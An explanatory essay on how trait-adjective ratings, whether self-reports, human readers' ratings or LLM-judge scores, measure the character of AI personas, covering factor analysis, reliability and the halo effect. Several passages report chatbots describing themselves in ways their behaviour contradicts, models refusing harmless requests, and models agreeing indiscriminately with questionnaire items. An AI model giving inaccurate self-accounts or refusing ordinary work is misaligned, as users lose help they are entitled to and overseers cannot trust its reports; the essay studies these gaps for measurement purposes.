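# How Well Trait-Adjective Ratings Capture the Character of AI Personas

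## What a trait rating says about an AI persona

An AI persona is the character a language model presents in conversation, either by default or because of a prompt or further training. People describe these characters much as they describe each other, with trait adjectives such as "warm", "honest" or "careless", which name lasting characteristics. In a trait rating, a person or a model (the rater) marks how well one of these adjectives fits the persona on a numerical scale, often from 1 to 5. The method comes from personality psychology, which has used it for about a century.

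Suppose a public library prompts its chatbot to be a friendly, patient helper and wants to know whether the result is warm. It could give the chatbot a questionnaire about itself (a self-report) and get an average of 4.7 out of 5. It could ask people to read and rate forty of the chatbot's conversations and get 3.6. Or it could instruct another language model to rate the same forty conversations (an LLM judge) and get 4.3. These figures are invented, but a spread like this would not be surprising even if nobody had made a mistake, because the three procedures measure different things under the same label.

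### Three numbers for one word

The 4.7 rating shows how the model answers a questionnaire about its character, not whether it behaves that way. Gregory Serapio-García, who helped develop a personality test for chatbots, warns in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts.

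The 3.6 measures the impression that forty conversations made on some readers, which may be exactly what a library needs to know. But that impression depends partly on the reader. Someone who likes the chatbot overall will tend to rate it higher on every flattering word, which psychologists call the halo effect. Averaging over many readers cancels their individual biases but leaves the ones they share. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, typically with 26 raters for each character on each trait. When they split the volunteers randomly into two halves, the patterns of which traits go together were almost identical, with a correlation of .998 (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). Even so, they describe their data as the shared structure of human impressions, not as the characters'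 true dispositions. This distinction matters more for an AI persona than for Severus Snape, who exists only in stories, because the model keeps producing new behaviour that can support or refute the impression.

The judge's 4.3 can be read as a forecast of what human readers would say or as a measurement of the trait itself. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the first, more modest reading and treats its judge's scores as estimates of the personality a reader would perceive in the text. On that reading, a judge is only as good as its agreement with people, and reported agreement varies a lot. In *PERSONA* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a chosen trait, three human experts and an LLM judge scored the same outputs without seeing each other's scores, and the average correlation was .91. Contreras (2026), in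 *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how 151 people and a panel of three judges rated the behavior of 25 models and found a correlation of .51. The difference is probably partly because outputs deliberately pushed toward or away from a trait are easier to tell apart than ordinary models' answers to everyday requests. The library's chatbot looks more like the everyday case, so .91 would be an optimistic estimate of how well the judge's ratings of it match people's.

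### Which target the number belongs to

Psychologists call the person being rated the target. The target is usually clear when people are rated, but for a language model it can be a single conversation, a persona under a given prompt, or the underlying model. A score for one may not hold for the others.

How a chatbot replies in a single conversation depends partly on the visitor. Someone who opens with thanks will get different replies than someone who is disputing a fine. A score for the persona averages over such conversations and hides how much they differ. A score for the model must also average over prompts, or it describes only the default persona. Prompts matter a great deal. St John's College, Cambridge reports that Serapio-García and his co-authors could move a model through nine levels of each trait they tested by changing the prompt, and that the changes carried over into the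 social media posts it wrote.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) likewise found that context, prompting method and model settings all shift the scores, and concluded that scales built for stable human personalities fit models badly. That conclusion is broader than it needs to be, because shifting scores are a serious problem for claims about "the model" but much less of one for claims about a persona whose prompt and settings stay fixed.

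A trait rating is hard to use if it is reported without the model version, the prompt and the kind of conversation, because readers can't tell which combination it describes. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested twelve open models, six of them pretrained models and the other six the same models after further training as assistants. Each model was given each question three times under every combination of three prompts and three randomness settings, which produced 27 answers per question. The average of those answers describes the model only across those conditions. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) instead keeps the combinations separate. It gave 75 personas to four models under five strategies, so each persona produced twenty separate targets.

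### Where the adjectives come from

Most rating forms for chatbots use a vocabulary based on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that languages develop single words for the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with each other. If so, a dictionary is a ready-made list of traits. In his 1993 history of the field, *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg credits the idea to Francis Galton, who used a dictionary in 1884 to estimate how many English words describe character.

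In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms for describing people and sorted them into traits ("sociable"), passing states ("afraid"), judgments of conduct ("excellent") and a remainder of physical features, talents and doubtful cases (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008, *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*). These categories overlap, since a word like "warm" both names a trait and praises the person who has it.

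Thousands of trait words are too many to work with, so psychologists used correlations to group them. Suppose three personas rate themselves 3, 4 and 5 on warmth, and readers rate the same personas 2, 4 and 3. Measured from their averages, the self-ratings are −1, 0 and +1, and the readers' ratings are −1, +1 and 0. The products of these pairs add up to 1. The squared values in each set add up to 2, so dividing 1 by √(2 × 2) = 2 gives a correlation of .5. If the readers had rated every persona one point lower, the correlation would still be .5, because it measures how similarly two sets of scores rank and space the targets, regardless of their level. A correlation also needs several targets, so the library can't calculate one yet from three numbers for one chatbot.

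A hundred adjectives give 4,950 pairwise correlations. Factor analysis is a way to find a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce most of them. A word's loading on a factor measures how closely the word follows that factor. If "kind" loads .8 and "trustful" .7 on the same factor and neither loads on any other, their correlation should be about .8 × .7 = .56. If "organised" loads only on an unrelated factor, its correlation with "kind" should be near zero.

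Louis Thurstone, one of the inventors of factor analysis, applied it to trait adjectives in 1934. He had 1,300 people each think of someone they knew well and underline the words that fit that person in a list of sixty adjectives. Five factors were enough to account for their answers. These were not the five factors used today, and Goldberg thinks the sixty adjectives were too haphazard a collection to produce those. Raymond Cattell later cut some 4,500 trait terms down to 35 variables, because larger analyses were too costly at the time, and reported a dozen factors that others could not reproduce. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight sets of ratings and found five recurring factors and nothing else of consequence.

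Goldberg found the same five factors when he had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives and grouped the words by meaning, which suggests that the five were not an accident of Cattell's short list. Psychologists call them the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and openness, which some prefer to call intellect. Goldberg places warmth under agreeableness, with kindness and trust, as opposed to hostility and selfishness.

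Saucier and Goldberg, who helped build the Big Five model, stress in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (2001) that trait words describe visible characteristics, not their causes. Calling a persona warm sums up how it comes across without explaining what in the AI model makes it so. They also found that the five factors appear more clearly in some languages than in others, and most clearly in English and German. If an analyst extracts only one factor, that factor is general evaluation, with all the favourable words at one end.

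Trait words may also group differently when people rate machines. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) repeated the lexical procedure for voice assistants in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*. They collected adjectives from a survey, from interviews after people had used the assistants and from 30,000 online reviews, added a standard list for humans, and reduced the total to 349. Then 744 people rated Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant on all of them. The ratings produced ten factors that did not match the Big Five. "Warm" was loosely grouped with "humorous", "playful" and "funny", while "kind" belonged to a different factor. Those assistants are crude compared with current chatbots, so the ten factors may well not hold for newer systems. But the study still gives reason to think that which words group together depends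 on what people are rating, so "warm" may not mean the same thing for an assistant as for a colleague.

### From answers to a score

Most questionnaires measure a trait indirectly, by asking how much the respondent agrees with a series of statements, usually on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reproduces some widely used items for agreeableness, including "Make people feel at ease" and "Insult people". The second item is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. Questionnaires include such items to catch respondents who agree with everything. If a model answers 4 to both statements, its average without the reversal is 4, which makes it look fairly warm. With the reversal, its answers become 4 and 2, which average to 3, the middle of the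 scale. This precaution matters here because researchers have found the same habit of agreeing in language models.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results across items, raters or occasions. The usual index of consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation with one another. Ten items with an average correlation of .3 give an alpha of .81, and twenty with the same average correlation give .90. Because alpha rises with the number of items, a high value is less impressive on a long scale than on a short one.

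Repeating a questionnaire shows how consistent its ratings are across occasions. John and colleagues report an average correlation of .85 when people retake a standard Big Five questionnaire after three months. The study of simulated users gave each persona its questionnaire five times with the items in a new order, and the trait score did not change in 61% of cases. These results don't show that models have steadier characters than people, because the people had three months in which to change and to forget their answers, while the model only had its questions reordered.

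Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named trait. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an early version of the Cambridge study, breaks validity down as psychologists do. A warmth score should agree with other measures of warmth (convergent validity) and much less with measures of something else, such as tidiness (discriminant validity). It should also relate to independent evidence of warmth, such as how the chatbot treats a rude visitor (criterion validity). As a rough benchmark, in human data that John and colleagues reanalysed, people's self-ratings correlated .55 on average with their peers' ratings of the same trait and .09, ignoring sign, with ratings of a different trait.

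### Consistent and still wrong

A measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. If the library used words per reply as its warmth score, two clerks counting the same replies would always agree, but they would be measuring length rather than warmth.

Questionnaires can fail in the same way even when their scales are internally consistent. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. The five resulting scales had alphas of .93 or more, but their average correlation with people's ratings of what the models actually wrote was .09. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain so low a correlation. The highest correlation possible with a noisy measure is the square root of that measure's reliability, and here that ceiling ranged from .55 to .78. So the scales measure something stable,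 but mostly not the behaviour that people rated. Contreras suggests that they measure a learned style of self-description, which would fit these results, though the study does not test where such a style comes from.

The Cambridge group reports that in larger models trained to follow instructions, questionnaire profiles were reliable and did predict behaviour. This conflicts less with Contreras's finding than it seems to, because the Cambridge group used prompts to shape personas, while Contreras compared models in their default state. A prompt that demands extreme extraversion can affect both the questionnaire answers and the social media posts, so the two may match because of the prompt. The Cambridge result is therefore weak support for using questionnaires to rank unprompted models.

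### Who relies on the ratings

Researchers who build simulated users, models that stand in for people in a conversation, use persona ratings to check whether the simulation stays in character. The 2026 study of such simulators combines 18 self-report items with 30 multiple-choice scenarios and 18 open questions that an LLM judge scores. *PERSONA* uses a judge to check whether an adjustment inside the model changed the intended trait. Serapio-García and his co-authors propose that their published test could help audit advanced models before release. This is not established practice, and an auditor would still need evidence of how the model behaves under the prompts that real products give it.

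## How a rater's attitude and standpoint enter a rating

Psychologists have studied the halo effect in ratings of people for more than a century. They have estimated how much a rater's liking for someone shifts the ratings and which words it affects most, and they have found that adding a second rater does not always reveal the effect. Almost all of the evidence comes from ratings of people, but it probably applies to AI personas too, because people rate them with the same words.

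### From Thorndike's cadets to an instructor on film

During the First World War, the US Army had officers rate their subordinates on physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, and emphatically instructed them to judge each quality independently. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) examined one very conscientious flight commander's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. The ratings of intelligence correlated .51 with those of physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Thorndike, who had seen the same pattern in ratings of industrial employees in 1915, thought these correlations were too high to reflect the cadets themselves. He concluded that raters were "suffusing ratings of special features with a halo" that belonged to the person as a whole.

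A correlation can't prove this, though. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. A rater may also judge likability and looks by separate standards that happen to favour the same people. Their examples are a football player who likes hearty men and finds muscular ones handsome, and a drama student who prefers wit and a lean face. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men lean, each rater's scores for likability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgement has influenced the other.

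Earlier experiments had only partly avoided this problem. In some, people rated strangers' personalities from photographs and gave attractive strangers better ratings. But someone who has only a photograph has to guess at personality. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether liking someone also changes ratings of things the rater can clearly see and hear.

A Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent gave two seven-minute filmed interviews, answering the same questions in both. In the warm version, he said he enjoyed class discussion and set work that students seemed to like. In the cold version, he said he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan then watched one version and rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating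 they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

Liking averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. A large majority of the students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while a large majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms split in much the same way. The warm group was about evenly divided on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group disliked it.

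To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. The difference in the original ratings must therefore have come from the soundtrack. He may also have softened his accent in the warm version, which silent films can't rule out, so the evidence for a halo effect is better for his looks than for his speech.

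The students were unaware of this. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less. Most stood by their denials in conversation afterwards. "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance," one of them insisted. The two easiest precautions when collecting ratings of a persona are to tell raters to judge each trait separately and to ask them afterwards whether they did. But the army's instructions do not seem to have made raters judge traits separately, and the Michigan students' answers were not reliable evidence of whether they had.

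### An equation for substance and attitude

Nisbett and Wilson's experiment shows that liking can change a rating, but not why it should affect one word more than another. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015), in *A model of "substance" and "evaluation" in person judgments*, proposed an equation that does:

Y = tT + aA + E

Y is one rater's rating of one target on one word. T is the substance, meaning the target's real standing on the trait, which is the same for every rater. The weight t is how strongly ratings on that word depend on T. A is the rater's attitude to this particular target, formed before the rating. The weight a is how strongly ratings on the word depend on A. It is positive for flattering words, negative for unflattering ones and zero for neutral ones, and Leising and his co-authors expected it to be almost identical to the word's evaluative tone. E is random error.

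The equation multiplies a by A, so attitude, however strong, makes no difference to the rating on a neutral word (a = 0). If the middle of a five-point scale counts as zero, then ratings, substance and attitude all run from −2 to +2. Suppose the library's chatbot is moderately warm (T = 1), and "warm" has the weights t = .8 and a = .25. A reader who likes the chatbot very much (A = 2) should give it .8 × 1 + .25 × 2 = 1.3, which is 4.3 on the original scale. A reader who strongly dislikes it (A = −2) should give it .3, or 3.3 on the original scale, after reading the same conversations. If "talkative" is a neutral word, the two readers' ratings on it should differ only by chance. On "gushing", with a = −.25, the critic's rating should be one point higher than the admirer's.

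The weights t and a can vary independently. Dean Peabody's word sets include pairs such as "firm" and "severe", which have about the same t but opposite signs for a. A word can also have a t of zero, which means it measures nothing real about the target. The researcher chooses what counts as T. Leising and colleagues suggest using intelligence test results for "smart". For "patient", a library could use the share of rude visitors whom its chatbot answers civilly.

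To test the equation, they recruited 209 volunteers, mostly students, and analysed the ratings of 189 after excluding careless and incomplete ones. The volunteers rated 15 well-known public figures on 30 adjectives, six for each of the Big Five, and reported how much they liked each figure. Their liking for the figures differed widely from person to person. Because everyone rated the same figures, if two volunteers rated a figure differently on the same adjective, the difference could not come from the figure.

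The design had no independent measure of T, so Leising and his co-authors derived one from the ratings. For each figure and each word, they averaged the ratings from people at each of the five levels of liking, then averaged those five averages. This way, admirers and critics counted equally, however many there were of each.

Averaged over all thirty words, liking made almost no difference, because it pushed ratings of flattering and unflattering words in opposite directions. The effect appeared in an analysis that included each word's desirability, as rated in an earlier study. The coefficient for liking multiplied by desirability was .134. A rater who likes a figure very much and one who doesn't like it at all are four points apart in liking, so on a very desirable word (+2) their ratings should differ by .134 × 2 × 4 = 1.07, or about one point on the five-point scale. On a very undesirable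 word the difference is about as large in the other direction, and on a neutral word it is close to zero. Desirability explained almost 90% of the variation between words in how strongly their ratings reflected liking. Researchers can therefore identify the words most open to halo beforehand by asking people how flattering each one is.

Raters with a neutral attitude toward a figure already favoured desirable words, by .279 points for each step of desirability. Strong liking raises that preference to .279 + .134 × 2 = .547, and strong dislike lowers it to .011. People who strongly disliked a figure therefore showed almost no preference between flattering and unflattering words. They seem to have dropped the usual assumption that a person has more good qualities than bad ones, so a hostile rater's scores can look even-handed.

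Two limitations of the study make the one-point figure less certain. Leising and his co-authors measured liking without manipulating it, so some admirers may have known different things about a celebrity than the critics did, though the Michigan experiment makes it more plausible that liking itself was responsible, at least in part. More seriously, the "true scores" were averages of the same ratings they served to explain, so a newspaper cliché about a celebrity counts as the truth if it has reached both admirers and critics. The ratings followed the true scores closely, with a coefficient of .82, but this is therefore not evidence that people judge celebrities accurately. Leising and his co-authors say that independent measures would be better. These should be easier to get for a persona than for a celebrity, since a researcher can put the same awkward request to a chatbot many times.

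### Agreement about nothing

Researchers usually take it as a good sign when raters agree and when the items on a scale correlate with each other. The equation shows how both can happen even when the words don't measure anything real.

If t is zero, each rating is just aA + E. The covariance of two raters' ratings across a set of targets, which a correlation rescales, is then a² times the covariance of their attitudes, provided their errors are unrelated. Because a² is positive for both flattering and insulting words, two raters who prefer the same targets will agree, and they will agree more closely the stronger the word's evaluative tone. If their preferences are unrelated, so are their ratings, and if their preferences are opposite, their ratings correlate negatively. Leising and colleagues imagine two people who are hopeless at judging intelligence but both hate men. Their ratings of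 various men's and women's intelligence could still correlate perfectly. In the same way, two reviewers who distrust one company's chatbots could agree on which chatbots are honest without checking any answers.

The same argument applies to scales. When one rater uses two words, the part of their covariance that comes from attitude is the product of the two words' attitude weights and the variance of the rater's attitudes. If ten flattering words each have t = 0 and a = .6, and attitudes and ratings are scaled to a variance of 1, then any two of the words correlate .6 × .6 = .36. Cronbach's alpha for all ten is 3.6 / 4.24 = .85, which most researchers would accept. Ten more words of the same kind raise it to .92. Both scales measure only how much the rater likes each target, and the longer one does so more precisely.

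Few real words have so little substance, but Leising and his co-authors found a weaker version of both effects in their data. Two words that each had an attitude weight of .30 correlated about .24 more than their substance alone would predict. Shared attitudes also raised agreement between raters, but much less, because two raters' attitudes to the 15 figures correlated only .12 on average. That correlation was low partly because the figures were chosen to divide opinion. Raters with more reason to like the same things, such as the team that built a chatbot, would probably agree more in their attitudes.

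In 1993, Oliver John and Richard Robins predicted that people would agree less on evaluative words, because each rater's likes and dislikes would add noise. Some later studies found this and others did not, possibly because their raters shared attitudes to different degrees. According to the equation, evaluative tone should lower agreement when raters' attitudes are unrelated and raise it when they are shared.

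Comparing ratings with an outside criterion does not test their accuracy well if the same attitude influenced both. Leising and colleagues give the example of a test that favours men, which would make raters who also favour men look accurate. Similarly, if a company compares readers' ratings of how "helpful" its chatbot is with users' thumbs-up, a high correlation might mean only that both groups like the chatbot.

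### Five reasons why two trait ratings correlate

A rater's attitude is only one of the reasons why ratings on different words correlate. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) distinguish five in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* and illustrate them with examples about people. The same five are easy to imagine in a study of fifty chatbots, each rated by a different person.

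Two qualities may have a common cause. If some developers train their chatbots on transcripts from a well-run help desk, those chatbots may greet people courteously and check facts before answering, so ratings of "polite" and "careful" will correlate. The correlation should disappear among chatbots that all had this training.

One quality may also cause another. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions gets more detail from its users and can give them better answers, so raters will tend to call the same chatbots "curious" and "helpful". A developer could test this by stopping the chatbot from asking these questions and checking whether its answers get worse.

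Ratings on two adjectives sometimes correlate because the words overlap in meaning. Ratings of a chatbot as "cautious" and as "hesitant" may both depend on how often it adds a warning to its answers. In that case, the correlation reflects how the English words are used rather than a link between two separate traits.

A rater's attitude can make ratings of different traits correlate. This happens when people who enjoy using a chatbot call it both "honest" and "intelligent" and people it has annoyed call it neither. Attitudes can differ because some raters are generous to chatbots in general, some chatbots are popular with everyone, or a particular rater happens to get on with a particular chatbot. A real feature of the target can also shape the attitude. Leising and his co-authors suggest that people like someone with a symmetrical face and therefore rate that person as more intelligent. Quick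 replies might similarly make people like a chatbot and therefore rate it as more honest.

Response style can also affect ratings. A rater who tends to agree with any description will give high marks for both "warm" and "cold". If only some raters do this, ratings on opposite traits can correlate positively, or less negatively than they should.

Leising and colleagues write each explanation for a correlation between two ratings as a formula that multiplies the strengths of the links connecting them. A common cause involves four links, because the cause affects two qualities and each quality affects its own rating. If one quality causes the other, there are three links. Shared meaning, attitude and response style each involve only two, because they affect both ratings directly. If every link had a strength of .6, a common cause would produce a correlation of .6⁴ = .13, one quality causing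 another would produce .22, and each of the remaining explanations would produce .36. Real links will vary in strength, but this arithmetic is a reason to expect that shared meaning and attitude will often contribute more to a correlation than any real connection between the qualities.

Leising and his co-authors cite an analysis by Chang and others that pooled 45 samples of ratings of people. When one acquaintance rated someone on two different traits, the two ratings correlated .16 on average. The correlation fell to .04 when the ratings came from two different acquaintances, and to .03 when one came from the person and the other from an acquaintance. Most of the apparent connection between traits was therefore specific to the rater, as one would expect from private attitudes and response styles.

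Using several raters deals with those private influences but not with overlap in meaning. Averaging can make a shared attitude harder to spot, because the resulting score is highly reliable but may mostly measure general popularity. Shchebetenko argues in the preprint *Personality Reported* that several sources can agree on a description of a person without establishing that the person regularly behaves that way.

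### Where the rater stands

In the equation, a word is equally flattering to everyone who uses it, which Leising and colleagues recognise is a simplification. If two people are equally fond of Todd, but one thinks "smartass" is a serious insult and the other thinks it is mild, the first will be more reluctant to call him one. In a small unpublished study, Leising and colleagues had 34 people rate the desirability of 118 questionnaire items. The group average was almost perfectly reliable (.99), but agreement between individual raters was .73.

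Some of these differences may be a matter of taste. Others, called orientation effects, come from the rater's standpoint, such as whether the rater gains or loses by the trait. The psychologist Guido Peeters distinguished traits that benefit the person who has them from traits that benefit the people who deal with that person. Being industrious or competent benefits the person who has the trait, whatever it does for others, while generosity mainly benefits other people. Andrea Abele and Bogdan Wojciszke later connected this distinction with the perspectives of actor and observer. People put more weight on agency (competence and drive) when they think about themselves, and more on communion (warmth and honesty) when they judge others.

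This might affect ratings of a shop's sales chatbot, for example. The owner gains if the chatbot is persuasive, but a customer may end up buying something he doesn't want. Suppose the attitude weight of "persuasive" is .25 for the owner and −.10 for the customer, and both like the chatbot very much (A = 2). Attitude then adds .5 to the owner's rating and subtracts .2 from the customer's. Their ratings differ by .7 of a point, even though they like the chatbot equally and agree about what it has done.

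In practice, standpoint often affects the other terms in the equation. The owner sees the sales figures and the customer sees one conversation, so they have different evidence about T. A customer who has just been refused a refund will also have a lower A. A form that records only the trait rating and liking can't separate these influences, so it would help to also record what each rater stands to gain or lose.

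Peeters's distinction is harder to apply when a chatbot rates itself. People usually benefit from their own competence, but a chatbot's competence benefits its users and its owner. The owner arguably takes the place of the person who has the trait, and there is no obvious reason for the chatbot's self-report to follow the pattern people show when they think about themselves.

Standpoint also affects whose ratings to trust. Simine Vazire, a psychologist who studies self-knowledge, proposed that other people know more than the self does about highly evaluative traits. Leising and colleagues derive a more conditional rule from their equation. On evaluative words, the group whose attitudes to its targets vary more should be less accurate, because that variation acts as noise. Strangers have little reason to prefer one target to another, so they may do better than people rating themselves, while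 a group of spouses and ex-spouses may do worse. By that reasoning, people recruited to read transcripts of several chatbots could be better judges of "honest" than a mixture of loyal and aggrieved users, even though the users have more experience with the chatbots.

"Orientation effect" is not a settled term for any of this, and researchers don't even agree on what the evaluative part of a trait word consists of. Cambon, in *La fonction évaluative de la personnologie*, reviews rival accounts from Charles Osgood in the 1960s to Peeters and then Jean-Léon Beauvois, who ties a trait's value to its usefulness in a given social system. Peeters's and Beauvois's accounts differ more in theory than in practice, since the traits that profit their holder are mostly also the socially useful ones. Shchebetenko provisionally uses Osgood's three dimensions (evaluation, potency and activity) and mentions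 agency and communion as an alternative. The research is therefore easier to find by searching for "self-profitability", "social utility" or "agency and communion" than for "orientation", which will turn up little of it.

### When halo is right

Good qualities may in fact occur together, in which case a rater who infers one from another will often be correct. Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022), in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, therefore distinguish valid from invalid halo. Halo makes the rating of a specific trait more accurate if the overall impression predicts that trait well. They also cite a warning from earlier work by Murphy and others that controlling halo sometimes does more harm than good.

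Their own study suggests that overall impressions can contain real information. At a university hospital in Hamburg, 196 applicants to medical school went through eight short interviews and role plays. Within 30 seconds of an applicant's entrance, raters judged whether the applicant seemed suited to studying medicine. They then rated the applicant's performance after the five-minute task. The two sets of ratings correlated at .49. Both weakly predicted how well students did in tests of communication skills 18 months later, and neither improved on the prediction from the other. Whether the same person had given both ratings made no difference to the prediction.

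Chatbots may be similar, since more capable systems may be better both at following an instruction to be patient and at getting facts right. A user who likes an accurate chatbot and therefore calls it patient would then usually be right. In the equation, A and T would be correlated. Leising and colleagues point out that their equation allows for this, but ratings alone can't show how much each contributes. Statistical indices of halo have the same problem, because a high correlation between two traits can be real or illusory. More generally, Saal (1980) judged that efforts to develop indices of rating quality had added to the confusion about ratings.

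The main reply to the objection is that halo also appears where no real connection justifies it. The Belgian instructor, for example, had the same face in both films. Klusmann and colleagues themselves describe another case, an experiment by Talamas and others in which people rated photographs of university students. Raters gave attractive students higher scores for intelligence, conscientiousness and expected academic performance, but attractiveness did not correlate with actual performance. Ratings of conscientiousness did predict performance, and they predicted it better once the researchers statistically removed the halo effect of attractiveness.

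There is also reason to be more suspicious of valid halo in personas than in people. Halo is informative only if likeability and other good qualities go together, and someone who works at being likeable can break that connection. Klusmann and his co-authors mention a study of short video introductions in which strangers judged narcissists particularly favourably. The part of narcissism most closely related to a good first impression was the tendency to exploit others and feel entitled. Similarly, a developer can make a chatbot's tone more likeable without making its answers more accurate. A claim that halo is valid for some group of chatbots therefore needs evidence from their behaviour, and it might no longer be true after the next update.

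Shchebetenko also argues against treating halo only as error, but for a different reason: evaluation is part of how people understand and apply trait words. This is a fair point if the question is how people see a persona. A library that wants visitors to feel welcome has no reason to subtract their fondness for its chatbot from the score. But if the library wants the more honest of two well-liked chatbots, even valid halo is of little use, because it raises both scores.

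## Choosing the words to rate

Halo is easiest to deal with before anyone has rated anything. Liking shifts ratings most on strongly evaluative words, so whoever writes a rating form can choose less evaluative ones. They can't drop every flattering word, though, because if honesty matters to a library, the form still has to cover it somehow.

### What makes a word a good item

Apart from evaluative tone, the properties that matter most are observability, breadth and clarity. Observability is how easily a rater can infer the trait from behaviour. Breadth, which some researchers call abstractness, is how many different kinds of behaviour count as evidence for it. A word is clear if raters know it and understand it in the same sense. "Talkative" does well on all three, since a few replies show how much a chatbot writes and little else counts as evidence. "Honest" is much harder to rate. A rater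 who doesn't know a library's opening hours can't tell whether the chatbot gave the wrong ones, and one rater may take the word to mean getting facts right while another takes it to mean avoiding flattery.

Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) measured several of these properties in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*. They asked 187 German speakers to describe themselves, two people they liked and two they didn't, in their own words. After removing unclear words, physical descriptions and the like, they had 876 adjectives. Another 456 people each rated about 175 of these from 0 to 100 on a single property, so every word got about 15 ratings per property. The properties were tone, observability, breadth, stability (whether the word implies something lasting), importance (how much it matters to know this about someone) and base rate (how many people the word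 fits).

Most of the adjectives were clearly favourable or unfavourable, and 56% were negative. A form limited to neutral words would therefore have few to choose from, and it would leave out much of what people want to know. Importance rose toward both ends of the desirability scale (it correlated .55 with squared desirability), and "honest", "respectful" and "reliable" had the highest averages. Observability was almost unrelated to tone (.15), so a researcher can favour observable words without filling the form with praise. Flattering words also tended to be broader, with a correlation of only .22 that rose to .40 when the other properties were held constant. An admirer can probably find something that fits a broad, flattering word more easily than a narrow one.

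Breadth was also the property on which people agreed least. The average of 15 ratings had a reliability of .98 for tone and .57 for breadth. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of items, implies that agreement between two single raters was about .77 for tone and .08 for breadth. One designer's judgment of which words are broad is therefore very unreliable.

Leistner and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same instructions and had it rate every word 15 times on each property. The last column below shows the estimated correlation without random error in either set of averages.

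| Property | Reliability of human averages | Correlation of GPT-4o with humans | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (desirability) | .98 | .95 | .96 |
| Observability | .78 | .67 | .77 |
| Base rate | .73 | .66 | .78 |
| Stability | .79 | .59 | .67 |
| Importance | .75 | .58 | .67 |
| Breadth (abstractness) | .57 | .23 | .31 |

GPT-4o's ratings of the words' tone were very close to people's, though more extreme. Its ratings might be less accurate for unfamiliar words. The researchers assume that all 876 words were in GPT-4o's training data, and the predictions of a smaller model built to rate desirability correlated .92 with people's ratings for words in its own training data but .65 for other words.

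GPT-4o's clear failure was on breadth, where its ratings correlated only .31 with people's even after correction for noise in the human ratings. Its own ratings were almost perfectly consistent (.97), so it seems to have been reliably rating something other than breadth. It also took "unstable" literally and rated it very low for stability, although calling a person unstable is usually a claim about lasting character. Its base rates correlated nearly as strongly with people's ratings of desirability (.71 after correction) as with people's base rates (.78). It rated "full of integrity" among the least important words, which is hard to reconcile with people ranking "honest" first.

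It seems reasonable to let a model sort a long list of words by tone, then have people check a sample and judge breadth themselves. *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* (Britz, Rader and colleagues, 2022) already provides ratings of these three properties.

Such lists are about people, however, and a trait that is easy to observe in a person may not be in a chatbot. "Well-groomed" was one of the most observable words in the German study, but it is useless for text. In *Agreeable and Conscientious, but Not Open-Minded*, Boucher, Honomichl and colleagues (2022) asked users of a digital intervention to rate its chatbot on the Big Five or say they couldn't judge. Users had significantly more trouble forming an impression of its open-mindedness than of its other traits, and their ratings of open-mindedness and extraversion were closer to neutral.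 A form without a "can't tell" option would hide this trouble, because a 3 out of 5 could mean "average" or "no idea".

Sometimes a chatbot can show only one end of a trait. Mayer and his co-authors had 34 people use three text chatbots, designed to seem extraverted, average and introverted, for four days each. People saw the first two as intended, but the third did not seem introverted, even though it used verbal cues taken from introverted people. Perhaps a chatbot that answers every message can't seem very reserved, whatever words it uses. If so, "quiet" is a poor item for rating most chatbots, though it works well for people.

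Völkel and colleagues offer a usable checklist for clarity in their study of voice assistants. They dropped slang ("snotty"), difficult words ("phlegmatic"), ambiguous words ("cool") and purely evaluative words ("awesome", "crappy"). They also dropped words that describe the assistant's effect on the user, such as "boring", but allowed "bored". Where the list had both "honest" and "dishonest", they kept only the positive form, because people often misread negations. However, this last rule removes natural reverse-keyed items and skews the form toward positive traits. Replacing "dishonest" with "deceitful" would avoid the negation and keep a negative item.

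### Cautious, timid, bold and rash

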